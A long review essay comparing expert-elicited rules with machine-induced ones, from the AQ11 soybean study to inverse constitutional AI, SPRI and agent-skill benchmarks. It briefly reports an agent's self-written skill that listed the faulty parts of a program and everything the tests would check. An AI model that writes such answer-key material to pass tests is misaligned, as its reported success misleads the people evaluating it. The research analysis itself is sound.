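AQ11 learned from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed. For each disease, it looked for conditions that fitted every case of that disease and no case of any other. Many sets of conditions usually pass this test, so the user also tells the program what kind to prefer, such as short ones (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*).

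Here is an invented example with two diseases:

| Case | Disease | Leaves | Seeds | Stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Normal | Abnormal | Normal |
| 2 | X | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal |
| 3 | Y | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal |
| 4 | Y | Normal | Normal | Normal |

To find a rule for X, the program starts from case 1 and looks for the broadest description of it that excludes cases 3 and 4. "Leaves normal" also fits case 4, and "seeds abnormal" also fits case 3, but the two conditions together fit only case 1. This description doesn't cover case 2, so the program starts again from case 2 and finds that "stem abnormal" is enough. The finished rule diagnoses X if the leaves are normal and the seeds abnormal, or if the stem is abnormal.

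The second half of this rule depends entirely on which cases the program has seen. An abnormal stem indicates X only because neither case of Y had one.

AQ11's rule for purple seed stain also has two halves. The first requires abnormal, discoloured seeds of normal size and five other conditions, including normal plant height. The second requires normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. So a plant can fully satisfy the rule without having purple seeds. The second half presumably works because no other disease in the training cases affected seeds this way and left the leaves normal. It would also fit a healthy plant with seeds damaged by insects.

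### A problem of ranking

| | Elicited rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses suggested per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Minimum score for a diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The pathologists' rules rarely left out the correct disease, but in about a quarter of the cases they ranked another disease above it. The pathologists evidently knew which signs went with which disease, but their rules were poor at weighing one disease against another. MYCIN's experts had a similar difficulty when they had to assign a number to a rule on its own.

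Some of the trouble came from the scoring. In the powdery mildew example, the plant also scores 0.79 for downy mildew, so PLANT/ds would list downy mildew as an alternative. But downy mildew grows on the lower leaf surface, and this plant had mildew on the upper surface. Michalski and colleagues write that if one of the important signs is missing, downy mildew is probably not the problem. Averaging doesn't reflect that judgement, because one failed condition among several lowers the score only a little.

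The team had also tried two other methods, multiplying the conditions' scores or taking the lowest one, and either would have ruled out downy mildew here. Averaging worked best overall for both sets of rules. For rules with alternative sets of conditions, the elicited rules used the higher of the two scores, while the induced rules combined scores *a* and *b* as *a* + *b* − *ab*, so that partial matches added up. The team chose these methods and the minimum scores by experiment. Giving each set of rules the scoring that suits it is reasonable, but if the team used the 340 test cases to choose, both sets of results are somewhat too favorable.

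Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, show how much accuracy depends on the scoring. They rewrote the elicited rules as strict logic, leaving out the confirmatory signs and any sign with a weight below 0.8, and requiring all the others. Accuracy fell from the original result, which they give as 73%, to 12.3%. It rose to only 51% when they instead accepted the disease whose rule came closest to being satisfied. All three results were based on the same statements from the pathologists. Similarly, a poor result in a test of generated principles may come from the judge model that applies them.

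### First drafts

The comparison also depends on how many chances the experts had to improve their rules. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, tells a version of the story based on an earlier paper by Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning*. In this version, the rules of Barry Jacobsen, a soybean pathologist, diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly, and the induced rules over 99%. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules at the computer and got them to 93%, but eventually gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

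Michie's numbers differ from those published in 1980, and he does not say which cases Jacobsen used for his revisions. If Jacobsen used the test cases, 93% is too high. But revision seems to have closed more than half of the gap, as one would expect from PUFF and R1.

Mooney and Ourston automated the revision with a program called EITHER, which started from the elicited rules and used up to 100 diagnosed cases to find conditions to drop or add. This raised accuracy by 26 points, from 51%. At every stage, the revised rules did better on new cases than rules a standard induction program derived from the same cases alone. So the pathologists' statements contained useful information that 100 cases did not. The advantage would probably shrink with more cases, but in many fields even 100 well-described cases are hard to get.

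### Which way the rain went

Outsiders have had trouble checking the original result because the public data are not the data Michalski and Chilausky used. The public file's documentation, *Large Soybean Database* (1988), dates from eight years after the experiment and lists Ming Tan and Jeff Schlimmer as the file's donors. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried some of the elicited rules on this file by hand and could not reproduce the published results, even for a simple rule like the one for brown stem rot.

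*Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) includes her letters and notes from 1991. She found 144 cases in which the stem was recorded as normal but the plant had lodged, meaning it had fallen over. Another 39 cases gave a canker colour for plants that had no stem cankers. She thought someone had probably reversed the codes for lodging, because swapping "yes" and "no" left only four cases of lodged plants with normal stems. Michalski's group sent her another file, but it was not the original either. It had 17 cases of each disease and 50 descriptors, while the public file had 35.

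The contradictions mattered little. When Edwards removed them, the average share of cases the rules identified correctly rose from 82.9% to 83.0%. The main change was 73 fewer false alarms from the rule for brown stem rot, the only rule that mentioned lodging.

Edwards's findings about rainfall are more troubling. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while AQ11's required normal or low rainfall. All ten cases of the disease in the public test file had normal or low rainfall, but all 17 in the file from Michalski's group had normal or high rainfall. Each rule therefore fits one of the files, and Edwards could not tell which was right.

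If the cases were recorded incorrectly, AQ11 would have learned the error. The new cases used for testing probably had the same error, so the test would have counted AQ11's mistakes as correct and the pathologists' correct answers as mistakes.

An error in the other direction may have affected the elicited rule for rhizoctonia root rot. The rule required low rainfall, but all ten public test cases had high rainfall, as did most of the cases in the other file. Edwards reversed the condition for her own analysis. Somebody may have misunderstood the pathologists or written the wrong sign.

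Even so, these two diseases account for only 20 of the 340 test cases. If the rainfall conditions had caused the elicited rules to misdiagnose all 20, that would explain about 6 points of a 26-point gap.

### Students who couldn't describe their own grading

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, tested the same idea on business students, without using AQ11. They gave the students descriptions of 100 hypothetical lecturers, each rated on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. Each student gave final grades on a five-point scale to an average of 95 lecturers, then tried to write rules that would reproduce those grades. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules. Only 14 of the 39 students who did the grading completed the rules to their own satisfaction, and those 14 wrote an average of about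 13 rules each.

For each of these 14 students, Ben-David and Mandel trained several models on 70% of the student's grades. They used the models and the student's rules to predict the remaining 30%, and averaged the squared errors.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.319 |
| Regression | 0.533 |
| OLM, a method that learns from ranked examples | 0.551 |
| Students' own rules | 1.269 |

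(All four averages are slightly too low, apparently because somebody divided the total for 14 students by 15. The comparison between them is unaffected.)

The neural network beat the rules for every student. The rules also did worse than it may seem, because the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so predicting the average grade for every lecturer would have given an error of about 1. Each student's own grades were the only standard, so a mistaken diagnosis or a misunderstanding with an engineer can't explain the rules' failure.

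The if-then format may explain some of this result. Four ratings with five possible values each make 625 combinations, which is a lot to cover with 13 rules. A student who cared mostly about teaching and a little about attitude could have said so in one sentence, and regression represents that kind of weighting directly. Ben-David and Mandel had recommended if-then rules because expert systems used them.

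Ben-David and Mandel say it would be wrong to conclude that learning from examples always beats asking people. They note that the task was simple and did not clearly require expertise, and that the students were not experienced decision-makers. Because the lecturers were hypothetical, the students may not have bothered to write more accurate rules. There were few students, and each graded a modest number of lecturers.

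Their most important caveat is that the students couldn't revise their rules. A student who saw their rules fail a lecturer they had liked could probably have fixed the problem in a minute. The experiment is good evidence that people describe their own judgements badly at the first attempt, but it can't show how well they would do with the feedback that knowledge engineers normally gave.

### Three medical problems

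In 1986, Michalski and colleagues tested AQ15, a successor to AQ11, on harder material, using patient records from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. They induced rules from 70% of the patients, tested the rules on the rest, and repeated this four times with different random selections. They also tried cutting each rule down to the single set of conditions that covered the most patients.

| Problem | Patients | Full rules | Cut-down rules | Specialists |
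|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from lymphography (imaging of the lymphatic system) | 148 | 81% | 82% | 85% (estimate) |
| Whether breast cancer would recur | 286 | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| Location of a primary tumour, out of 22 | 339 | 39% | 29% | 42% |

The induced rules did about as well as the specialists, without the large advantage they had on soybeans. But nobody wrote down the specialists' rules, so AQ15's rules were compared with the specialists' judgement. This fits the idea that much of the gap on soybeans arose when the pathologists turned their judgement into rules.

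The lymphography figure is weak, because it is a specialist's estimate of how often colleagues are right, and nobody had verified the diagnoses. For the other two problems, five cancer specialists and four oncologists took tests. The descriptors for these problems were also known to be incomplete, which limits how well any rules based on them can perform. Unlike a physician, AQ15 could not get more facts about a patient.

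### Rules a chess master couldn't read

Cutting the breast cancer rules from 160 conditions to 7 did not reduce their accuracy, and a physician could have read the shorter version in a few seconds. But cutting the tumour location rules lowered accuracy by ten points. Length matters because the attraction of rules over a neural network is that people can read them.

By 1985, Donald Michie's machine intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh built expert systems only by induction. He had come to think that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words, and that examples offered a way to get around this problem. But he also thought that an expert system had to explain its decisions in terms an expert could relate to, and some induced rules failed badly at this.

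His main example is a chess endgame in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. The task is to decide whether the rook's side can force the capture of the knight, or checkmate, within a few moves. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, first worked out 49 attributes for describing a position. His induction program then took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree, a branching series of 84 tests, from 715 example positions. The tree was as accurate as the best conventional program Quinlan could write, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster.

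The tree was "completely opaque" to a chess master, who according to Michie could not make sense of even parts of it. Michie's group saw the same thing with other chess problems, and their industrial associates saw it with circuit board faults and process control. Michie thought this opacity was tolerable in some applications, but he worried about it in software for nuclear power stations and missile warning.

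Mooney and Ourston say such rules are hard to follow because induction produces a flat list or a tree of raw observations, without the intermediate ideas an expert would use to organise them. For example, a chess master thinks in terms of pins and forks, but an induced tree classifies a position directly from its attributes. Clancey had complained of missing structure in MYCIN too, but MYCIN's rules at least came from people who knew that structure.

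But induced rules are not always opaque. Jacobsen could read the soybean rules well enough to adopt them. They dealt with one disease at a time and used descriptors he worked with every day. Michie's remedy for larger problems was to have people divide them into smaller ones, then induce a short rule for each. WILLARD, which forecast severe thunderstorms, had 30 such modules and could explain its reasoning on demand. Michie says it compared favourably with the national forecasting centre on several test cases, but gives no figures. This remedy brings back some of the old work, because someone who understands the subject has to decide how to divide it.

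### What AQ11 got from experts

Ben-David and Mandel object that AQ11 already used knowledge from experts, so the soybean experiment compared induction plus some elicitation with elicitation alone. The clearest example is the descriptors, such as leaf spots, halos and the side of the leaf where mildew grows, which helped the program a lot. Michie knew of no source for such attributes except a specialist, although he thought specialists found them easy to name. Specialists often named too many, and induction left the useless ones out of the rules, but it couldn't add one that nobody had recorded.

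The diagnoses also came from pathologists. If they habitually mistook one disease for another, AQ11 would have learned to do the same, and its 97.6% accuracy would count those mistakes as correct. Sometimes outcomes are available and are a better source. The breast cancer rules were based on what had happened to patients five years after surgery. Michie describes a student, Helmut Braun, who induced rules for forecasting the Dow Jones index in two ways, from a professional forecaster's past predictions and from what the index had done. Michie generally expects the second method to do better. But many questions that developers want principles for, such as whether an answer is tactful, have no later outcome that shows who was right.

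The machine's rules also depended on which cases it was given. The public soybean data contain 19 diseases, but the experiment left out four of them, which had only 17 training cases between them. A grower whose plants had one of those four would have got the wrong diagnosis or none. An induction program can't produce rules for situations missing from its cases, whereas XCON's experts could at least have mentioned a rare exception if something had reminded them of it.

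With induction, experts therefore no longer had to state rules, which was the slowest and least reliable part of their job. They still had to supply the features and usually the answers, and somebody had to collect a good range of cases.

A language model can now suggest the features too, as in the work of Spangher and colleagues, and developers can use one to induce a constitution from people's recorded preferences. It writes its criteria in ordinary language, so they should be much easier to read than Quinlan's tree, but the model may not actually apply the criteria it writes. People also still have to supply the preferences. If they all preferred longer answers, the model may well propose that a good answer is thorough, and held-out preferences from the same people will confirm it.

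## Constitutions extracted from human preferences

Constitutional AI uses a model to turn principles into preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reverses this, using a model to find principles that would explain preferences people had already expressed, much as AQ11 found rules that fitted diagnosed soybean plants.

### From choices to a constitution

The method starts from preference data (pairs of answers and people's choices between them) and has five steps:

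1. A language model reads one pair and the choice, and proposes short rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers use two prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, because they found it hard to get both good and bad traits from a single prompt.
2. An algorithm groups candidate principles that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one candidate from each group, picked at random.
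4. The language model applies each remaining candidate to every pair. It votes for one of the two answers or marks the candidate as not relevant.
5. The program compares these votes with people's choices, drops candidates that seldom apply or don't help, and keeps the best few, usually five.

These few principles are the constitution. To test it, the researchers give it to a judge model, which picks an answer from each pair without seeing what the person chose. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the person agree, and guessing would give 50%.

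Two numbers describe a single principle. Its coverage is the share of all pairs to which it applies. Its accuracy is the number of correct votes divided by the number of pairs to which it applies. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| Principle: choose the answer that... | Applies to | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives more detail | 90 | 54 | 36 | 90% | 60% | 18 |
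| uses a numbered list | 40 | 28 | 12 | 40% | 70% | 16 |
| corrects a dangerous mistake in the question | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8% | 100% | 8 |

Findeis and colleagues rank principles by correct votes minus wrong ones, so the principle about detail comes first even though it is the least accurate. By default, they also drop any principle that applies to less than 10% of pairs, because one that fits only a few pairs may do so by luck. Here, this cutoff removes the principle about dangerous mistakes, which was never wrong and is probably the one a developer would most want to keep.

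### Recovering planted rules

The researchers first tested the method on preferences they had made up, so they knew which rules it should find. Each set had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. One set was based on arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, another on a preference for truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third on the reverse of that preference. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs judged by people, both in its original form and with every choice reversed.

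| Preferences | Judge without a constitution | Judge with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The made-up sets are a lenient test because the judge was scored on the same pairs used to write the constitution. For AlpacaEval, the researchers wrote each constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65.

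The extracted principles mostly matched the planted ones. The exception is a preference that the paper describes as green over blue, whereas the constitutions recommend answers that praise blue. The paper's description is probably wrong, because the best constitution, which mentions blue twice, scored 97%. Ten of the 30 pairs were about colour, so a judge that got all of them wrong could have scored at most 67%.

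The reversed sets show that a constitution can make a judge act against its own preferences, though this is hard for some models. With the same constitutions, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed AlpacaEval choices, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo matched only 39%. But reversing GPT-4o's usual picks matched 72%, so the five principles did slightly worse than a single instruction to choose the worse answer would have done if GPT-4o had followed it perfectly.

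Without testing and filtering, and with candidates picked at random from the groups, accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on the arbitrary tastes and from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices. The model's first guesses about why people chose an answer were evidently poor, and checking them against the data accounted for most of the method's success.

### What real annotators rewarded

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases nobody had planted. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, selected those that looked problematic, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from three sources. The sources were AlpacaEval; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models; and PRISM, in which 1,396 people from many countries talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects. The table gives each principle's accuracy, with its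 coverage in brackets.

| Principle: choose the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |
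| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

An accuracy well below 50% means people usually chose the answer the principle didn't favor. They disliked vagueness in every dataset, but they tended to prefer neutral answers in PRISM and reject them in Chatbot Arena. A constitution extracted from one of these groups could therefore be wrong for the other.

The model labeled one answer "overly lengthy" in 97% of pairs, so it presumably picked the longer answer whether or not it was too long. Longer answers tend to contain more information, which some of the people who chose them may have wanted.

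The researchers also wrote constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, who had made 12 and 9 choices. For the first user, the judge's accuracy rose from 83% to 93%, or about one more correct choice out of 12. There were too few choices to hold any out for testing, and one of that user's principles, to select the response that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'", seems to come from a single pair. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people in PRISM differ consistently in how much they reward features such as length, but that a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these differences well. A personal constitution would probably need much more data.

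### Good summaries and good principles

Suppose annotators chose the longer of two answers in 80 of 100 pairs, and the more accurate one in 60. The principle "choose the longer answer" would reconstruct 80% of their choices, and "choose the more accurate answer" only 60%. The first principle describes these annotators better, even on held-out choices, but a model trained on it would learn to pad its answers.

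High reconstruction accuracy also doesn't show that annotators used the principles. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and note that different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case, in which two models each wrote a constitution from PRISM and the constitutions reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. One favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern and kept to a character's traits. The other favoured answers that invited the user to say more, gave detailed cleaning steps and offered advice on managing cash flow. A developer who had run only one of the models might have assumed its list described the annotators' values.

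Some of these principles are so narrow that they can hardly be values. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles each applied to at most about two of the 520 training pairs. The principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs but 59% on new ones. PUFF's builders could have made the same mistake by writing a rule for each patient.

A good reconstruction depends on the judge model as well as the constitution. If one response is a short numbered list and the other a long paragraph, each may satisfy a different principle. A plain list of principles doesn't settle which matters more, so the judge has to decide and may fall back on its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues compared a judge with a simple majority vote of the same principles, and the two agreed on only 73% of pairs. Averaged over three datasets and six models, the judge reconstructed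 64.5% of choices and the vote 60.7%. Rewriting weak principles using examples they got right and wrong raised these figures to 65.5% and 64.6%, so the judge added less when the principles were clearer.

### Starting from people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) argues that choices alone are the wrong starting point. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One model replies that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other says at greater length that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben", and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second reply. A model given only this choice might infer that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the first reply seemed a little snarky and dismissive.

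Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses two kinds of text. The first is the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A model rewrites each reason as a general principle, an algorithm groups similar principles, and a model summarises each group. The researchers then score the summaries by how well they predict the choices, with a penalty for those that seldom apply. The second is what people in PRISM wrote about how AI should behave in general, before talking to any of the models. These statements have no choices attached, so the researchers favour principles from groups whose members closely agree. The final constitution has five principles from each source.

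General statements are meant to capture what ordinary choices miss. If both answers in nearly every pair are harmless, no principle about harm will predict which one people chose. In HelpSteer2, only 2.5% of the written reasons used a word connected with safety, compared with 10.7% of the PRISM statements. For words connected with fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

An annotator's reason for preferring one reply to another is the kind of justification Compton and Jansen trusted, because it explains a particular comparison. But Grounded Constitutional AI then removes that context by prompting the model not to refer to specific things in the reason. The finished constitution includes both "Prioritize natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints" and a principle in favor of clear, detailed, step-by-step instructions. Each was presumably right for the replies it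 came from, but the constitution has no rule for when a judge should prefer one to the other.

### The survey

Bell and colleagues wrote a second constitution with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the HelpSteer2 choices but not the reasons given for them. All ten of its principles are about being clear, helpful or detailed, and several nearly repeat each other. The team then recruited 101 people in the United States, 51 of whom compared the two constitutions, shown in random order.

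| Question | Preferred the grounded constitution | Preferred the inverse constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 |
| For governing AI used by the US population | 40 | 10 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 |
| More acceptable to people with different values | 25 | 10 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 |

People who preferred the grounded constitution often mentioned accuracy. That constitution includes principles about factual information and about avoiding false or harmful information, while the inverse constitution has no principles on either. Each person explained two of their preferences, and all 70 explanations that valued safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the grounded constitution. Those who preferred the inverse constitution mostly wanted direct answers or found its wording clearer.

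The other 50 people each rated six principles one at a time, three from each constitution. The grounded constitution's advantage disappeared. The inverse constitution's principles had slightly higher averages on all nine questions, although only the difference on fairness was statistically significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that few people will object to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user" on its own, and that they notice the lack of anything about harm only when they see the whole list. Anyone who asks experts to approve generated principles one by one could miss a gap in the same way.

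The survey is good evidence that people prefer a constitution that mentions truth and harm, but much weaker evidence for writing one from annotators' reasons. The grounded constitution was written from both those reasons and the general statements from PRISM, while the inverse constitution used neither. The principles people praised, such as acting impartially and not giving harmful information, sound more like the general statements than the reasons. A third constitution, written from the reasons alone, would have separated the two effects.

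### Training on the two constitutions

Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each constitution. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the copies scored 62.4% and 62.1%. The small difference is unsurprising, because neither constitution contains any history or chemistry. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, is more informative because the grounded constitution calls for impartial, unbiased behaviour. The grounded constitution's model scored 42.3% and the other 42.7%, with almost identical measures of bias.

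The models did differ on 100 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the inverse model's. However, they did the labelling themselves, and at least one label looks harsh. Asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the inverse model wrote a mild piece warning readers not to believe a rumour about a waterproof phone. The researchers labelled it as both misinformation and a harmful or violent suggestion. The choice of constitution probably affected behaviour on dangerous requests, but how much is uncertain.

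### Choices or reasons

The best argument for extracting principles from people's choices, rather than from interviews, is that people reward things they don't mention. Chen and colleagues compared what people said mattered to them in the PRISM survey with how they rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely related to the ratings as measures of the qualities it had asked about. Similarly, the business students could grade lecturers but couldn't write down their own grading rules.

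People may also invent reasons for their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and 91% of the time they didn't notice. Many then justified the rejected answer. One person who was shown an answer calling Lucifer a planet praised it as "specific and accurate". A model that turned this explanation into a principle would be using a reason that had nothing to do with the person's choice.

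But this experiment also casts doubt on choices as evidence of preferences. People who can't tell which of two answers they picked a moment ago may not have had much of a preference, and Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some participants who didn't report the swap still gave explanations that fitted their original choice, so stated reasons can contain real information about a choice even when an experiment is designed to separate the two.

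The case for asking annotators for their reasons rests partly on the flurk example, where one choice fits several principles and the annotator can rule some out. Chen and colleagues add some support with their finding that length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity in written feedback, including feedback on previous conversations. A specific request was therefore a good guide to how people rated responses. Broad priorities were a poorer guide to the effect of such concrete features, but people who valued a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it. They may have known what quality they wanted without knowing which features of the text conveyed it.

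There is also a moral argument for using people's stated reasons, even if they describe their choices inaccurately. A constitution is supposed to guide a model's behaviour, and people may not want it to copy their habits. Someone who usually picks the longer answer when tired could sincerely object to a rule that rewards length.

Findeis and colleagues show that annotators' choices follow patterns the annotators might not endorse, but they didn't ask the annotators, so they can't show that the annotators were unable to state those patterns. Bell and colleagues show which constitution people approve of, but didn't test which one better predicts new choices. A fairer comparison would use the same people and the same pairs, extract one constitution from their choices and another from their reasons, and test how well each predicts held-out choices and whether those people accept its principles.

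Until somebody does this, the two sources are probably most useful as checks on each other. A developer who finds that "choose the longer answer" explains 58% of choices could show the annotators that principle and ask whether they would want a model trained on it. If they say no, the developer has found a bias to correct for, and should leave the principle out of the constitution however well it predicts their choices.

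## Model-written guidance tested against expert guidance

A constitution that predicts people's choices may still be a poor guide for a model that has to act. A more direct test is to give a model written guidance before a task, from experts in some runs and from a model in others, and compare the results. Researchers who ran this test on emotional support reported that model-written principles did as well as psychologists'. In similar tests on software agents, instructions that a model wrote without trying them out were of little or no use.

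### Principles for one question

General principles leave a lot to interpretation. A rule against harmful answers doesn't settle what would be harmful to a particular person. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, therefore have a model write new principles for each question. Their method uses a base model, which does the writing, and a critic model, which scores it:

1. The base model reads the question and drafts principles for answering it. It may also see a few example principles.
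2. The critic comments on the draft and scores its usefulness from 1 to 5. If the score is below 4, the base model revises the principles, up to four times.
3. The base model writes an answer that follows the principles.
4. The critic scores how closely the answer follows them, and the base model revises it within the same limits.

Suppose someone writes that their friends have stopped calling since they lost their job. The base model might draft a principle that the answer should acknowledge the hurt before suggesting other reasons for the silence. The critic might flag that the principle leaves out the job loss, and the next draft would include it. But the critic has no more information about this person than the base model has, and neither model receives feedback on whether the advice worked.

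### The psychologists' principles

The researchers tested SPRI on cognitive reappraisal, which means helping people reinterpret their situation so that they feel better. They compared it with the approach in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which gave models principles written by clinical psychologists. In that study, clinical psychologists also judged the models' answers.

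In the SPRI test, four base models, all far weaker than today's best, answered 30 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 scored how well each answer followed the psychologists' principles and how empathetic it was. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Guidance | Match with the psychologists' principles (1 to 10) | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| SPRI, no example | 7.7 | 4.6 |
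| SPRI, irrelevant examples | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| SPRI, one of the psychologists' principles as an example | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Psychologists' principles, six steps | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Psychologists' principles, one step | 8.7 | 4.3 |

Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI's performance as "on-par" with that of the psychologists' principles. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they write that SPRI "performs as well as expert-written rules".

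The first column doesn't support this. Even with an expert example, SPRI closed only about half the gap between no guidance and the psychologists' principles applied in six steps. The paper's main results leave out the one-step version, which scored higher on this measure. Without the expert example, SPRI closed almost none of the gap, and three of the four models scored about the same as with no guidance or slightly worse. Irrelevant examples didn't help either, so the improvement seems to have come from what the psychologist wrote and not just from seeing what a principle looks like.

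But the first column is also unfair to SPRI, because it measures agreement with the psychologists' text. An answer that helped in a way the text doesn't mention would lose marks. The expert example complicates this, because it showed SPRI part of the text that GPT-4 was marking against.

SPRI's answers scored higher on empathy than answers guided by the psychologists' principles, which scored the same on average as answers written without guidance. This counts in SPRI's favour, but reappraisal is meant to change how people see a situation, and an answer can be warm without doing that. The earlier study found that GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with psychologists' ratings, but no psychologist rated SPRI's answers. Neither score measures whether the person who wrote the post would have felt better.

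The researchers also tested whether each method differed significantly from the runs without principles, but they didn't test SPRI against the psychologists' principles. The claim of parity therefore rests on two averages, one favoring SPRI and the other favoring the psychologists' principles. SPRI probably made these models sound more empathetic. To find out whether its principles are as good as the psychologists', somebody would have to repeat the comparison without the expert example and have psychologists rate the answers blind, as specialists did for MYCIN's prescriptions.

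### Skills for software agents

A software agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and read the results. Researchers can often check automatically whether an agent has completed its task. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when needed.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river records. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

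"Curated" here means that people chose and checked the skills. Contributors drew them from public collections or their own experience. The team screened the task descriptions for AI-written text but doesn't report screening the skills, so a model may have drafted some of them. The team also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and used skills well above average in quality, so most users should expect a smaller gain. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents performed substantially worse when they had to decide which skills to open, and worse still when the researchers added distracting ones.

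Li and colleagues also tested three agents with skills the agents wrote themselves. Each agent first wrote skills for a task without solving it. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task in a new session with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
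| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Bad instructions can't fully explain this, because in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers audited, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, so something else in the set-up probably lowered these scores. In one Claude Code run, the agent produced a correct file while preparing to write its skill, but the run ended before it submitted an answer. An earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), found an average drop of only 1.3 points.

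Some self-written skills misled the agents that used them. In one task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written skill gave the coordinates' unit as millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

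The clearest success for a self-written skill was also suspect, because the skill was closer to an answer key than to a general procedure. The agent had written it inside the environment where the tests would run, and the skill listed the faulty parts of that program and everything the tests would check.

Unread skills were less of a problem in *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks. Excluding one model, agents opened their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, but the skills rarely improved accuracy. This makes it more likely that the instructions themselves were of little use.

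### Files that repeat the manual

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents instructions such as how to run the project's tests. Developers can write it themselves or have an agent write it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of file with no file. The 138 tasks came from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written the file themselves. Each of four agents tried each task once, and an attempt counted as a success if it passed a set of tests.

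| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
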